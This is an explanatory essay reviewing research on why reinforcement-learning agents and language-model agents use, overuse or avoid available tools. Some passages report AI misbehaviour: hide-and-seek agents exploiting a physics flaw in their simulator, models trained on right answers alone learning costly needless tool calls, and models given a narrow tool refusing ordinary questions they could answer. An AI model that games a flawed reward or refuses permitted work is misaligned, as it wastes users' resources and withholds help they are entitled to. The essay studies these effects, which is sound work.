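In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) wanted agents to use unfamiliar actions well without further training. In their main test, an agent places tools so that a ball reaches a target. The 2,111 tools include ramps, fans and trampolines. Before the task, a separate program uses observations of a test ball bouncing off each tool to summarise the tool's behaviour as a list of numbers. The policy scores each tool using this summary and the current situation, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

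In this design, a new tool gets its first score from its resemblance to tools that have earned rewards. This builds the past-reward explanation of the clerk's behaviour into a machine. Newness has no influence, because the summary describes what a tool does and doesn't record whether the agent has used it before. Two tools with the same summary get the same score, even if the agent has used one a million times and the other never.

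Training on a fixed set of tools made the agents rely on particular ones. Jain and colleagues countered this by offering a random selection of tools in each round and rewarding varied choices. Agents trained without the random selection did better on familiar tools and worse on unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with both measures could use fans and conveyor belts reasonably well without having seen any in training, though less well than new tools of a familiar kind. In one task, an agent that learned the new tools from scratch took about 3 million steps to do as well as the pretrained agent did immediately.

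These results concern success at the task. Every available tool in the main tests was new, so those tests could not show whether the agent prefers new tools to old ones. To test for such a preference, a researcher could offer the agent equal numbers of old and new tools with matching summaries and count how often it chooses each kind. On this design, the agent should choose both equally often.

### Boxes and ramps

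Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) studied new uses for old actions in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They had simulated agents play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab an object and lock it in place. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for handling objects.

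At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in all, seekers discovered they could climb from a locked ramp onto a box, hold on to it and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

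The reward, not the boxes themselves, explains this last use of a box, even though nobody had planned for it. A policy that chooses partly at random will sometimes grab a box, and the learning algorithm makes the grab more probable if it helps. The boxes were there from the first game, yet hiders built no shelters for 25 million games. They moved and locked boxes much more once shelters had begun to earn reward. Schiller's chimpanzees, in contrast, stacked boxes when there was nothing to reach.

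Baker and colleagues also describe agents that are rewarded for novelty and may be closer to the chimpanzees. Some earn extra reward for reaching situations they have seldom visited, and others for results they failed to predict. Such an agent would handle an unfamiliar box even if the box were useless for hiding. Its interest would depend on curiosity, meaning that its designer had made it seek novelty before it met the box.

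### Having an option and using it

Designers can also reward an agent for having options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure called *empowerment* that could serve as a goal for almost any agent. Formally, it is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it senses afterwards, that is, the largest amount of information that its choice of action could carry into its later observations:

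empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later observation, I is the information they share, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not worked out how it might affect their lives.

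When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Salge and colleagues use a maze in which an agent can step north, south, east or west or stay put. In an open square it can reach five positions in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a dead end it can reach two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. A new action that jumps two squares north would raise the agent's empowerment in the open square to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. A second action that also moves it one square north would add nothing, and neither would an action whose effects the agent can't sense.

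An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to acquire the ability to jump, but it won't necessarily jump. Salge and colleagues stress that the calculation covers only what the agent could do, and that the probabilities in the formula differ from those that govern its behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies a version of the measure to people working with robots, and likewise uses these probabilities to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do.

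Using an option can even reduce empowerment. If the agent can jump only once, it can reach six positions before the jump and perhaps five afterwards, so it should save the jump unless jumping leads somewhere with more options. Similarly, a clerk who cared only about empowerment would be glad to have the label-maker but might not use it, to save the labels. White's competence motive, which is satisfied only by having an effect, explains the labelled light switch much better.

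Empowerment does apply to the moment when an agent notices a new possibility for action. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the label-maker had been in the drawer for years, finding it would raise the clerk's subjective empowerment but not the objective kind. Discovering a possibility can therefore make a situation more valuable to an agent, even if the agent has no current use for that possibility. The same paper argues that pursuing a particular objective narrows the range of actions an agent will take, and so lowers its empowerment.

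Salge and colleagues call empowerment task-independent. They suggest, but don't claim to have established, that evolution has produced animals that behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no specific goal. Even in an artificial agent, though, the measure depends on someone's choice of which outcomes count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. An agent whose sensor ignored labels would gain nothing from a label-maker. Keeping one's options open is also a goal that exists before any particular option appears, so such an agent values new options because of what it already seeks.

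### When the new action is a description

Giving a language model a tool adds the tool's name and a description of what it does to the model's input. Strictly speaking, this doesn't give the model a new action, because the model writes text one token at a time, usually choosing each token with a softmax over a fixed vocabulary, and a tool call consists of the same tokens as any other text. The description plays much the same role as the summary of a tool's behaviour in Jain's agents. Training determines how much a given description raises the probability of a call, and rewording the description can change that probability even if the tool stays the same.

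Also unlike the optimistic agent, a model in use normally doesn't update its parameters. The result of each call becomes part of the model's input, and a useless call makes further calls less likely only if its result has that effect.

### Tools without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as agents, three times each. He told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They had tools for storing, finding and deleting notes and for messaging a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's last message in one cycle became its starting point in the next.

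All the models used the tools, but how much they used them varied widely. Average memory operations per run ranged from 16 for Grok 4 to 38.7 for Claude Opus 4.1, and average messages from 0.7 for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. What they did also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in all three of its runs. In other runs, the model carried out experiments, such as trying to predict its own behaviour.

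The agents' use of memory may reflect their instructions rather than a pull from the action itself. It looks like a pull because the agents were told they would receive their full history at the start of each cycle, so storing notes as well may have gained them little over ten cycles. But the instructions also included the line "You maintain a database of memories", which reads as a description of the agent's job. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and directed it to choose actively what to explore. An agent that followed these instructions already had something to do, even if nobody had assigned a topic.

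Szeider gave every agent the same tools, yet different models took up different activities. He attributes these patterns mainly to training data. In contrast, sticks and boxes largely determined the form of the chimpanzees' play. Because all the agents had the same tools, the experiment can't show what any tool contributed. Szeider reports that no agent asked for more capabilities. In one run, o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ants and wrote a program to test it. It had no way of running code, so it worked through the program in text and listed four bugs.

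In one Gemini 2.5 Pro run, the agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by sending the operator a message. It read its stored notes instead, and afterwards wrote that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to do so. This is weak evidence of a pull, since the model may have produced an explanation to fit what it had already done.

### A way out of the conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) were interested in whether language models have preferences that matter for their welfare. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, they gave models a more specific option, leaving a conversation, and offered it in three ways, each with its own weaknesses.

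| How the researchers offered the exit | What the model had to do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Call a tool described in its instructions | The model may lose track of it in a long conversation |
| String | Write a special word | Writing a word to make something happen may be unfamiliar |
| Prompt | Answer a question, asked after its reply, about whether to leave or continue | The order of the answers matters, and the model may misread the question |

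In the prompt version, the researchers asked the model to choose, whereas the tool and the string only made an exit available. An answer to the prompt in favour of leaving is therefore weaker evidence that an available action attracts the model. In all three versions, the researchers told the models that choosing to leave would not affect the conversation.

Three open models were given ways to leave as they continued real conversations between people and chatbots. They left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the way of leaving. The researchers think the true range is about 0.06 to 7 per cent, partly because earlier replies written by another model could, for unknown reasons, raise the rate up to fourfold, and partly because the models sometimes misread the prompt. For example, when a user had been asking for translations, a model might treat the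 question about leaving as one more text to translate. Such errors accounted for 1,852 of the 8,319 conversations in which Qwen2.5-7B favoured leaving.

Rewording the offer of an exit mostly changed how often the models left, but switching between the tool, the string and the prompt also changed which requests they left. If the models had a single stable wish to avoid certain conversations, those requests should have overlapped more across the three methods. Ensign and colleagues reply that people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question, and they don't think this makes preferences unimportant.

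Most models tended to leave when users were abusive, asked for something harmful or disgusting, or told the model it had made a mistake, and they consistently stayed for some other kinds of request. On a purpose-built set of 1,630 requests, most of them harmful, the median rate of leaving was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open models. If the mere availability of an exit strongly attracted these models, they should have left all kinds of conversation more often.

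One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, did leave all kinds of conversation. On 59 neutral requests that gave it no apparent reason to go, it chose to leave 59.15 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned leaving first, and 10.8 per cent when it mentioned continuing first. Only the order of the two sentences differed, and it changed the rate by 48 percentage points. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect of order changed direction from one set of requests to another, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed bias. A larger Hermes model trained on the same additional data did not leave everything, so those data alone can't explain the smaller model's behaviour. The researchers suspect that something went wrong in the smaller model's training.

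They also tried to check whether the presence of any tool would change what a model did, by giving Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word and should have been useless. But the model called it in response to awkward requests, and in its written reasoning it described the call as a way to avoid answering directly. If that reasoning is accurate, the tool had a use that its designers had not foreseen, so it could not serve as a useless option for comparison.

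The same model sometimes called the exit tool and, when the conversation continued, called it again 5 to 15 times before answering the user. It seems to have overlooked the statement that the tool would not end the conversation, and this misunderstanding explains the repetition better than a compulsion to use the tool would. Qwen3-8B, whose written reasoning often mentioned that statement, treated the tool as a way to report a preference.

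## Why do language-model agents call tools they do not need?

Most language-model agents have a task, unlike the agents that Szeider left to themselves. They may call unneeded tools for several reasons, which have different implications for whether goals drive the calls. A model that underestimates its own ability calls a tool to get the right answer. If training rewarded only right answers, the model has no reason to avoid unnecessary calls. A model that calls a tool merely because it fits the request would be more like the clerk who labels the light switch.

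### How common is it?

*SMART* measures overuse by finding the questions that a model answers correctly without tools, then offering it tools and counting how many of those questions lead to at least one call. The overuse rate is

O = α × β

where α is the share of all questions that the model can answer alone, and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80 questions out of 100 alone and calls a tool on 40 of the 80, its rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. A model that can answer only 20 questions alone can't have a rate above 20 per cent, even if it calls a tool every time, so a low rate may just mean that a model is weak.

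In a test on school maths problems, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, made needless tool calls over 30 per cent of the time, and Llama's overuse rate was above 50 per cent. In a later test on the same problems, Llama answered about 82 per cent correctly without tools. If it could solve about as many alone in the first test, it called a tool on more than 60 per cent of those.

The researchers also gave 50 of these problems to XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on OpenAI's GPT models, and told them to use tools only when necessary. Both still made needless calls and took about ten times as long as GPT alone. XAgent saved results to files for no reason, and AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer. That call can't have been an attempt to find the answer, but it may have been one to check it.

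### When does a task need a tool?

School maths is only one kind of task, and whether a task needs a tool depends on the model. Sun and colleagues therefore built When2Tool, a benchmark that covers three reasons a model might need a tool.

| What limits the model | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the calculation | Add 20 and 20 | Multiply two numbers in the billions |
| Knowledge | Name the capital of France | Give the date of a treaty that the researchers invented |
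| Reliability over many steps | Say what a one-line program prints | Trace a program through 20 rounds of a loop |

There is also a medium level, where most models sometimes succeed without tools and sometimes fail. The main test has 750 tasks at each level. No model can have learned the invented facts, so models have to look them up.

Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on the 750 easy tasks, or about two per task. Some of these calls were needed. Without tools, Llama got only about 75 per cent of the easy tasks right, partly because the "easy" tasks include recalling the MD5 hash of a common word, a 32-character string that a model can give only if it has memorised it. So perhaps 190 of the tasks did need a tool. But even if Llama made three calls on each of these, it made more than 900 calls on tasks it could do alone.

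The correction matters more for weaker models. Qwen3-1.7B could do only 37 per cent of the easy tasks without tools, so more than half of the 864 calls it made on them may have been useful, even though the total looks like overuse.

### Telling a model to economise

Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect, so a stronger instruction is a better test of whether they call tools to please the user. Sun and colleagues also told six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. The table shows the six models' average results with and without this instruction.

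| Difficulty | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Points lost per call saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 | 11.3 |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 | 16.9 |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 | 31.5 |

The instruction reduced calls more on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the paper's conclusion that it reduces calls indiscriminately is a little too strong. But the instruction clearly removed useful calls too, and each lost call did more harm on a hard task, where the model usually can't get the answer any other way.

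A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that each task produces some tendency to call a tool, and that a call follows whenever the tendency is above 5. Easy tasks produce tendencies spread evenly from 4 to 7, and hard tasks produce tendencies from 5 to 9. An instruction that lowers every tendency by 2 stops all the calls on easy tasks, but also half of those on hard tasks. The instruction makes the model less inclined to call without making it any better at telling which tasks need a tool. (The numbers are invented.)

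The results also varied widely between models. Qwen3-4B cut its calls on the whole test from 2,118 to 484 and lost 18.5 points of accuracy. The two Llama models also made fewer calls but became slightly more accurate, so at least some of the calls they cut were useless. Even after being told that calls are expensive, Llama 3.3 70B made about 1,100 calls on the 750 easy tasks. A wish to please the user is a poor explanation of those calls, because the model had little reason to infer that the user wanted more of them.

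### Do models misjudge what they can do?

A language model might use a calculator it does not need because it underestimates its arithmetic, just as people who underestimate their memory set more reminders than they need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* argues that models do underestimate their abilities. To measure each model's unaided ability, the researchers had it answer school and competition maths problems 1,024 times each without tools. It then answered each problem eight times with the option of running Python code. Models that judged their abilities well should have called the tool less on problems they nearly always solved alone.

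The models did not consistently call tools more often on problems they were less able to solve without them. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on each problem that it solved alone more than 90 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they almost never solved alone.

A simpler comparison in the same paper, using only school problems, shows how much models differ. A problem counts as within a model's ability if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts.

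| Model | Calls per problem within its ability | Calls per problem beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 |

GPT-5.2 rarely called the tool, and did so twice as often when it needed help as when it didn't. ReTool-32B, which its developers had trained specifically to use code in maths, called it about three times per problem whether or not it needed help.

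These results show that models' tool calls don't track their ability well, but they don't show that mistaken self-assessment is the cause. The evidence for the mistaken self-assessment is the same calls it is meant to explain, which is also the difficulty with Lewin's needs. Testing this explanation requires a separate measure of how a model rates its own ability.

Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without a tool, and used its answers to decide which tasks it should attempt alone. They also tried making this decision from the probability that the model would begin its response with a tool call. When both methods allowed about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1 per cent using the model's answers and 85.6 per cent using its probability of calling. The difference was similar or larger at most lower numbers of calls. The model's answers about its ability are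 therefore a slightly better guide to when it needs a tool than its inclination to call one, which suggests that its calls don't simply follow from what it says about its ability.

Training offers another test, since correcting a model's view of its abilities should reduce overuse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports training models to prefer solutions with few tool calls over solutions to the same problem with many. Calls fell by 23 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 83 per cent in ReTool-32B, and accuracy rose slightly in both. But this training directly favours fewer calls, so it would probably have reduced them even if the models' estimates of their own ability had been accurate all along or had not changed.

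*SMART* comes closer to teaching self-assessment. Its training examples divide over 3,000 questions into steps, each with a reason why the model's own knowledge is enough or why it needs a tool. On the school maths problems, which were not part of the training, Llama 3.1 8B's calls fell from 2.53 to 0.76 per problem after training, with no loss of accuracy. However, GPT-4o wrote the reasons, so Llama may have learned a general rule, such as doing short sums itself and looking up recent events, without learning anything about its own limits. It also still made some needless calls, which the researchers attribute partly to excessive caution about calculations.

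When Sun and colleagues instead based the training examples on each model's own successes and failures, Qwen3-4B did not call tools less often. It made 0.94 calls per task before training, 0.95 after training on 900 examples and 1.00 after training on 6,000. If the model made these calls mainly because it didn't know its own abilities, examples tailored to those abilities should have reduced them. Sun and colleagues caution that a different kind of training might work better.

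When open models had only irrelevant tools, they still called a tool in 37.5 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as leading models. Underestimating their own abilities would not explain these calls unless the models also overestimated the tools.

Still, misjudgement can explain why models also call tools too seldom, which a general pull towards tools cannot. Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, the model that over-called most in their main test, 450 tasks of three linked steps each. It made only 985 calls for these 1,350 steps, and when the researchers steered it towards making more, its accuracy rose from 62 to 80 per cent. A model with a constant pull towards available tools should have called them too often here as well.

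### What if training rewards only the right answer?

Developers often train models to use tools through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. The number of tool calls does not affect the reward.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 95 per cent of the time when it answers directly and 97 per cent of the time when it makes one tool call. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.95 for answering directly and 0.97 for using the tool. Training therefore favours the call unless the penalty for making it is more than 0.02. The model makes 50 calls for each extra right answer, which may be justified for questions about drug doses but not for trivia questions.

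*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* states the general condition. A call pays when

P(right with tool) − P(right without) > λ × (extra cost of the call) ÷ R

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is how much the training penalises cost. If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the call pays even if it adds only one right answer in ten thousand.

In their own training, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which doubles the break-even penalty to 0.04. To rebalance the reward, they subtracted 0.05 for each call in a response that reached the right answer. The table applies several reward schemes to the same question.

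| Reward scheme | Direct answer, 95% right | One call, 97% right | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.95 | 0.97 | the call |
| The same, and a call costs 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.94 | the direct answer |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong | 0.90 | 0.94 | the call |
| The same, but a right answer with one call earns 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | the direct answer |

The researchers' first piece of evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without a penalty. During training, its tool calls on a separate set of competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem, which was more than the researchers estimated a right answer could reasonably require.

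After further training with the penalty, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, averaged over three sets of problems, and its accuracy fell by about 1 point. A 32B model made about 60 per cent fewer calls with no loss of average accuracy. The clearest result was for the 7B model on school maths, where its calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem while its accuracy stayed at 92 per cent. Nearly all of those calls had been unnecessary. On one set of competition problems, however, its accuracy fell from 40 to 36 per cent, so some of the calls it stopped making there may have been useful.

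The fall in calls is weak evidence about the cause, because a penalty can suppress a behaviour whatever caused it. The researchers also doubled the number of answers that the algorithm compared for each problem, so the penalty was not the only change. The rise in calls during ordinary training is better evidence, and together the two results make a good case that the reward matters. All this training used Python and maths, and the researchers note that other tools may give different results.

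The 95 and 97 per cent example may also make the process look more direct than it is. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, 16 in the standard version, and the model learns nothing from the problem if all of them are right. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get all 16 right about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). Training on the easiest problems therefore does little to encourage or discourage calls. The model probably learns to call the tool on harder problems, where calls help more, and then does the same on easy ones. This would resemble a person reaching for a new gadget because many earlier ones were useful.

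But rewarding only right answers does not always lead to many calls. ZeroTIR-7B, another model trained this way, averaged only 0.21 calls on school problems within its ability, while general-purpose open models without this training averaged 0.86. Some of these may have learned to call tools in other ways, but rewarding right answers on maths problems can't be the only cause of unneeded calls.

### Requests that fit the tool's form

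To call a tool, a model has to fill in its *parameters*, which for a tool that checks game prices might be a title and a region. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, suspected that models call a tool when the details of a request fit its parameters exactly, even if the tool does the wrong job. They named this tendency *structural alignment bias*.

In the paper's main example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks whether Nintendo Switch games are on sale. The request includes the title and region the tool requires, but the tool can't check the PlayStation Store.

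The researchers built 5,050 such cases and tested five models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters (here, the numbers a model learns in training). They counted an error whenever a model's most probable first output was the marker that opens a tool call. When they paired requests with tools at random, no model made errors in more than 0.2 per cent of cases. When the request fitted the tool, the highest error rate was 41.9 per cent. It rose to 90.4 per cent when they gave each tool up to four more blanks and added matching details to each request.

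These are the figures for the worst model in each condition. The best of the five, Watt-Tool, made errors in 10.5 per cent of the original cases. The comparison with random pairs also changes two things at once, because a tool for Switch games is much closer in topic to a question about PlayStation games than a randomly chosen tool is.

A further experiment separated the effect of fit from that of topic. The researchers kept the request and the tool's name the same but replaced one of the tool's blanks. In the Switch tool, for example, a blank for the region became one for whether to include downloadable extras. One detail in the request then matched no blank, and the request didn't supply what the new blank required. Errors fell by 58 per cent in Qwen3-8B and by 83 per cent in Watt-Tool. Removing a blank or adding an unmatched one also reduced errors. The tool was useless throughout, so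 a large share of the errors must have depended on how well the request fitted the tool's blanks. The remaining errors may have come from the similarity in topic or from a partial fit.

Of the findings about tool overuse, this is the closest to a pull from a perceived possibility for action. When a request exactly fits a tool, a model can make a complete, well-formed call, and models then call the tool more often, though doing so serves the user no better. Fit may also help explain unnecessary calls to tools that do work. A request to add 20 and 20 fits a calculator as well as a request to multiply huge numbers, so a model that responded to fit would call the calculator for both. A search tool whose only input is a query fits almost any message, including the "hi" that led Agaram to search Wikipedia.

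Past reward could still explain the unneeded calls. In ordinary use, a request that supplies every input a tool takes is usually a request for that tool, so such a match is a good cue that a call will succeed. A model may have learned to rely on this cue because it nearly always worked. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from general training on text or from training with tools.

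### Does a model know that it needs no tool?

The remaining explanation is that a model has the information it needs about a task but does not use it when choosing what to do. Sun and colleagues support this with a classifier, or *probe*, that predicted from a model's internal activity whether the task needed a tool.

The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. This is the probability that the probe ranks a task that needed a tool above one that didn't. For example, suppose three tasks that needed a tool get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that didn't need one get 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs with one task of each kind, and the probe ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

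The probe's AUROC was at least 0.86 for every model even among the easy tasks alone, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models "already know" when they need tools, but a model can contain this information without knowing it, just as a tree's rings record its age without the tree knowing how old it is. Much of the information about whether a task needs a tool is in the request itself, for example in the length of the numbers, so any system that represents the request in detail will contain it. The probe learned to turn that information into a verdict by training on 900 tasks labeled with the correct verdict.

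The probe may also have learned which types of task a model tends to fail. If a model can never work out hashes, a probe that recognises hash tasks will predict its failures well without detecting any self-assessment. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out that the probe relies on superficial signs of difficulty. When they applied the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B to six sets of general-knowledge questions, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80. So some of what it learned applies to other tasks, but probably not all of it.

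On a stricter standard, a model knows something only if the information can guide what it does or says. The models meet this standard to some degree. They gave up more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones when told to use tools sparingly, and Qwen3-4B's answers about its own ability were a usable guide to that ability. But the probe recovered more information than the model showed any sign of using, so it would be wrong to assume that a model making an unnecessary call knows perfectly well that it needs no tool.

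What a model writes about its decision can also differ from what it does. When the researchers asked the Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the models wrote that they would call one but then failed to produce a valid call. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent. This is the reverse of overuse, and it shows that a stated intention to call a tool is not a reliable sign that the model will call it.

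### Changing the decision from outside and from inside

If a model fails to use information about whether it needs a tool, telling it the answer at the right moment should reduce needless calls. Sun and colleagues used the probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether a tool was needed, then began the model's response with a sentence stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model wrote the rest of the response and could still act against that sentence.

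On average, the six models made 0.66 fewer calls per easy task and lost 1.1 points of accuracy. On hard tasks, they made 0.24 fewer calls per task and lost 0.8 points. Telling the models to economise had removed fewer calls on easy tasks and reduced accuracy far more at every difficulty level. So it is possible to remove many needless calls and keep most of the useful ones, if something shows the model which tasks need them.

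One short sentence is often enough to prevent these calls, so they are not compulsive. But this doesn't show that the models had already worked out whether they needed a tool, because the probe worked that out and the models received its answer in a written sentence. A person who knew which tasks needed a tool could have written the same sentences.

The researchers' explanation does not cover Llama 3.3 70B's results. Without an added sentence, the model made 4,377 calls across the whole test. It made 2,976 when the researchers set the probe to recommend a tool for most tasks, and 2,804 when they set it to recommend direct answers for most tasks. What the sentence recommended therefore made little difference, but adding one removed about a third of the calls and raised accuracy by more than 5 points. Many of this model's calls may have depended on its response starting with a call, rather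 than on any assessment of the task. When the researchers forced the opening of a direct answer or a tool call instead of suggesting one, they could control the model's calls, but accuracy fell sharply when they forced many direct answers.

Liu and colleagues instead intervened inside the model, on its *attention weights*, which control how much one part of a text influences the model's processing of another. They identified one small group of weights that made a refusal more likely when the tool's purpose didn't match the request, and another that made a call more likely when the details fitted the blanks. When the model wrongly called the tool, the first group had less influence, and the second had more, than when it refused.

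The researchers then strengthened the first group and weakened the second. The table shows error rates on tools they had not used to find the weights, so the figures differ slightly from those above. The last three columns cover tools with four extra blanks.

| Model | Original tools | Four extra blanks | With an instruction to refuse unsuitable tools | With adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
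| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 90% | 76% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 82% | 66% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41% | 91% | 66% | 21% |
| ToolACE-2.5 | 38% | 68% | 68% | 11% |
| Watt-Tool | 9% | 40% | 38% | 13% |

The adjustment mainly affected unsuitable calls. A separate test was needed to check this, because a model that had stopped calling tools altogether would also make fewer errors here. On that test, where calling a tool was correct, no model's accuracy fell by more than 4 points.

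This is better evidence than the probe's that the models contain a relevant signal but give it too little weight, because the researchers changed the model's own processing without telling it what to do. A process that responds to the tool's purpose seems to compete with one that responds to the fit between request and form, and the second often has the stronger effect. Norman and Shallice's model of human action involves a similar competition. But the signal in Liu's experiment concerns whether a tool is relevant, not whether the model could manage without it, so the same weights may not explain why Llama uses a calculator to add 20 and 20.

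### Does overuse serve the trained objective?

Users usually want answers that are right, quick and cheap, but training that rewards only right answers ignores speed and cost. Under such training, a call that raises the chance of a right answer from 95 to 97 per cent serves the objective, even if the user would rather not pay for it. This kind of overuse is independent of the user's interests, but it still depends on what the model learned to pursue.

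Other calls serve neither. A tool for Switch games can't answer a question about PlayStation games, and some calls even cause a model to miss questions it would have answered correctly without a tool. These calls are independent of the objective of giving right answers in the sense that they do nothing for it on that occasion. But the model may make them only because similar calls once earned reward. Training adjusts general tendencies, and a tendency that usually earns reward will sometimes produce an action that doesn't, just as an extensively trained rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants.

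Curiosity is an unlikely rival explanation, since there is little uncertainty about the sum of 20 and 20. Past reward is much harder to rule out. To test it, researchers could take two copies of a model that has never used tools and train them to use tools on different sets of requests. In one set, a request that supplies values for all of a tool's parameters would nearly always need that tool. In the other, it would need the tool only half the time, so the match would not help the model decide whether to call it. If both copies then called irrelevant tools with matching parameters equally often, reward during tool training could not explain the bias. The bias might instead come from the text the model first learned from, in which people who have all the details for a form usually go on to fill it in.

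## What else changes when a model is given a tool?

Having a tool can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't use it. In the test by Paturi and colleagues, one model could answer nearly all the general-knowledge questions without a tool, but failed three-quarters of them when it had a useless tool, which it seldom called. Counting needless calls misses this effect, and motivation to use the tool doesn't explain it.

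### Right answers that disappear

The researchers paired each of the 500 general-knowledge questions with one that did need the tool, such as how far Mars is from Earth at the moment. The models answered each general-knowledge question in three conditions: without the tool, with access to it, and with access to it just after using it on the paired question. In a fourth condition, they answered only the paired question, to check that they could use the tool when they needed it.

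When the useless tool was present, the average share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 per cent. The table's last column shows the effect of adding an instruction that tools are optional.

| Model | Right without the tool | Right with the useless tool | Called the useless tool | Right with the useless tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
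| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite failed 383 of 500 questions when it had the tool but called it only 39 times, so at least 344 failures involved no call. Grok called the tool 80 times and answered every question correctly. Failing to answer and calling the tool are therefore separate effects, although they may be linked in Llama, which called the tool in most trials.

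Paturi and colleagues' explanation is that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on their job. Flash-Lite wouldn't name an anemometer when it had a weather tool. Treating a tool this way is often sensible, since a developer who connects a model only to a weather service may well be building a weather assistant.

The instruction restored about 70 per cent of the lost answers, ranging from 54 per cent in Flash-Lite to 86 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper calls it one sentence, but it is four, and the last tells the model to answer directly instead of refusing when the tool doesn't suit the question. That would reduce refusals whatever their cause, so the recovery is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding than the researchers suggest. It would help to test only the sentence that says tools don't limit what the model may answer.

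Llama may also have had trouble turning the tool's results into an answer. On questions that needed the tool, it called the tool every time but answered correctly in only 35.0 per cent of trials. With the instruction, it called the tool about as often and answered correctly in 87.2 per cent. A mistaken belief about which questions it may answer can't explain these failures, because these were the questions the tool was for.

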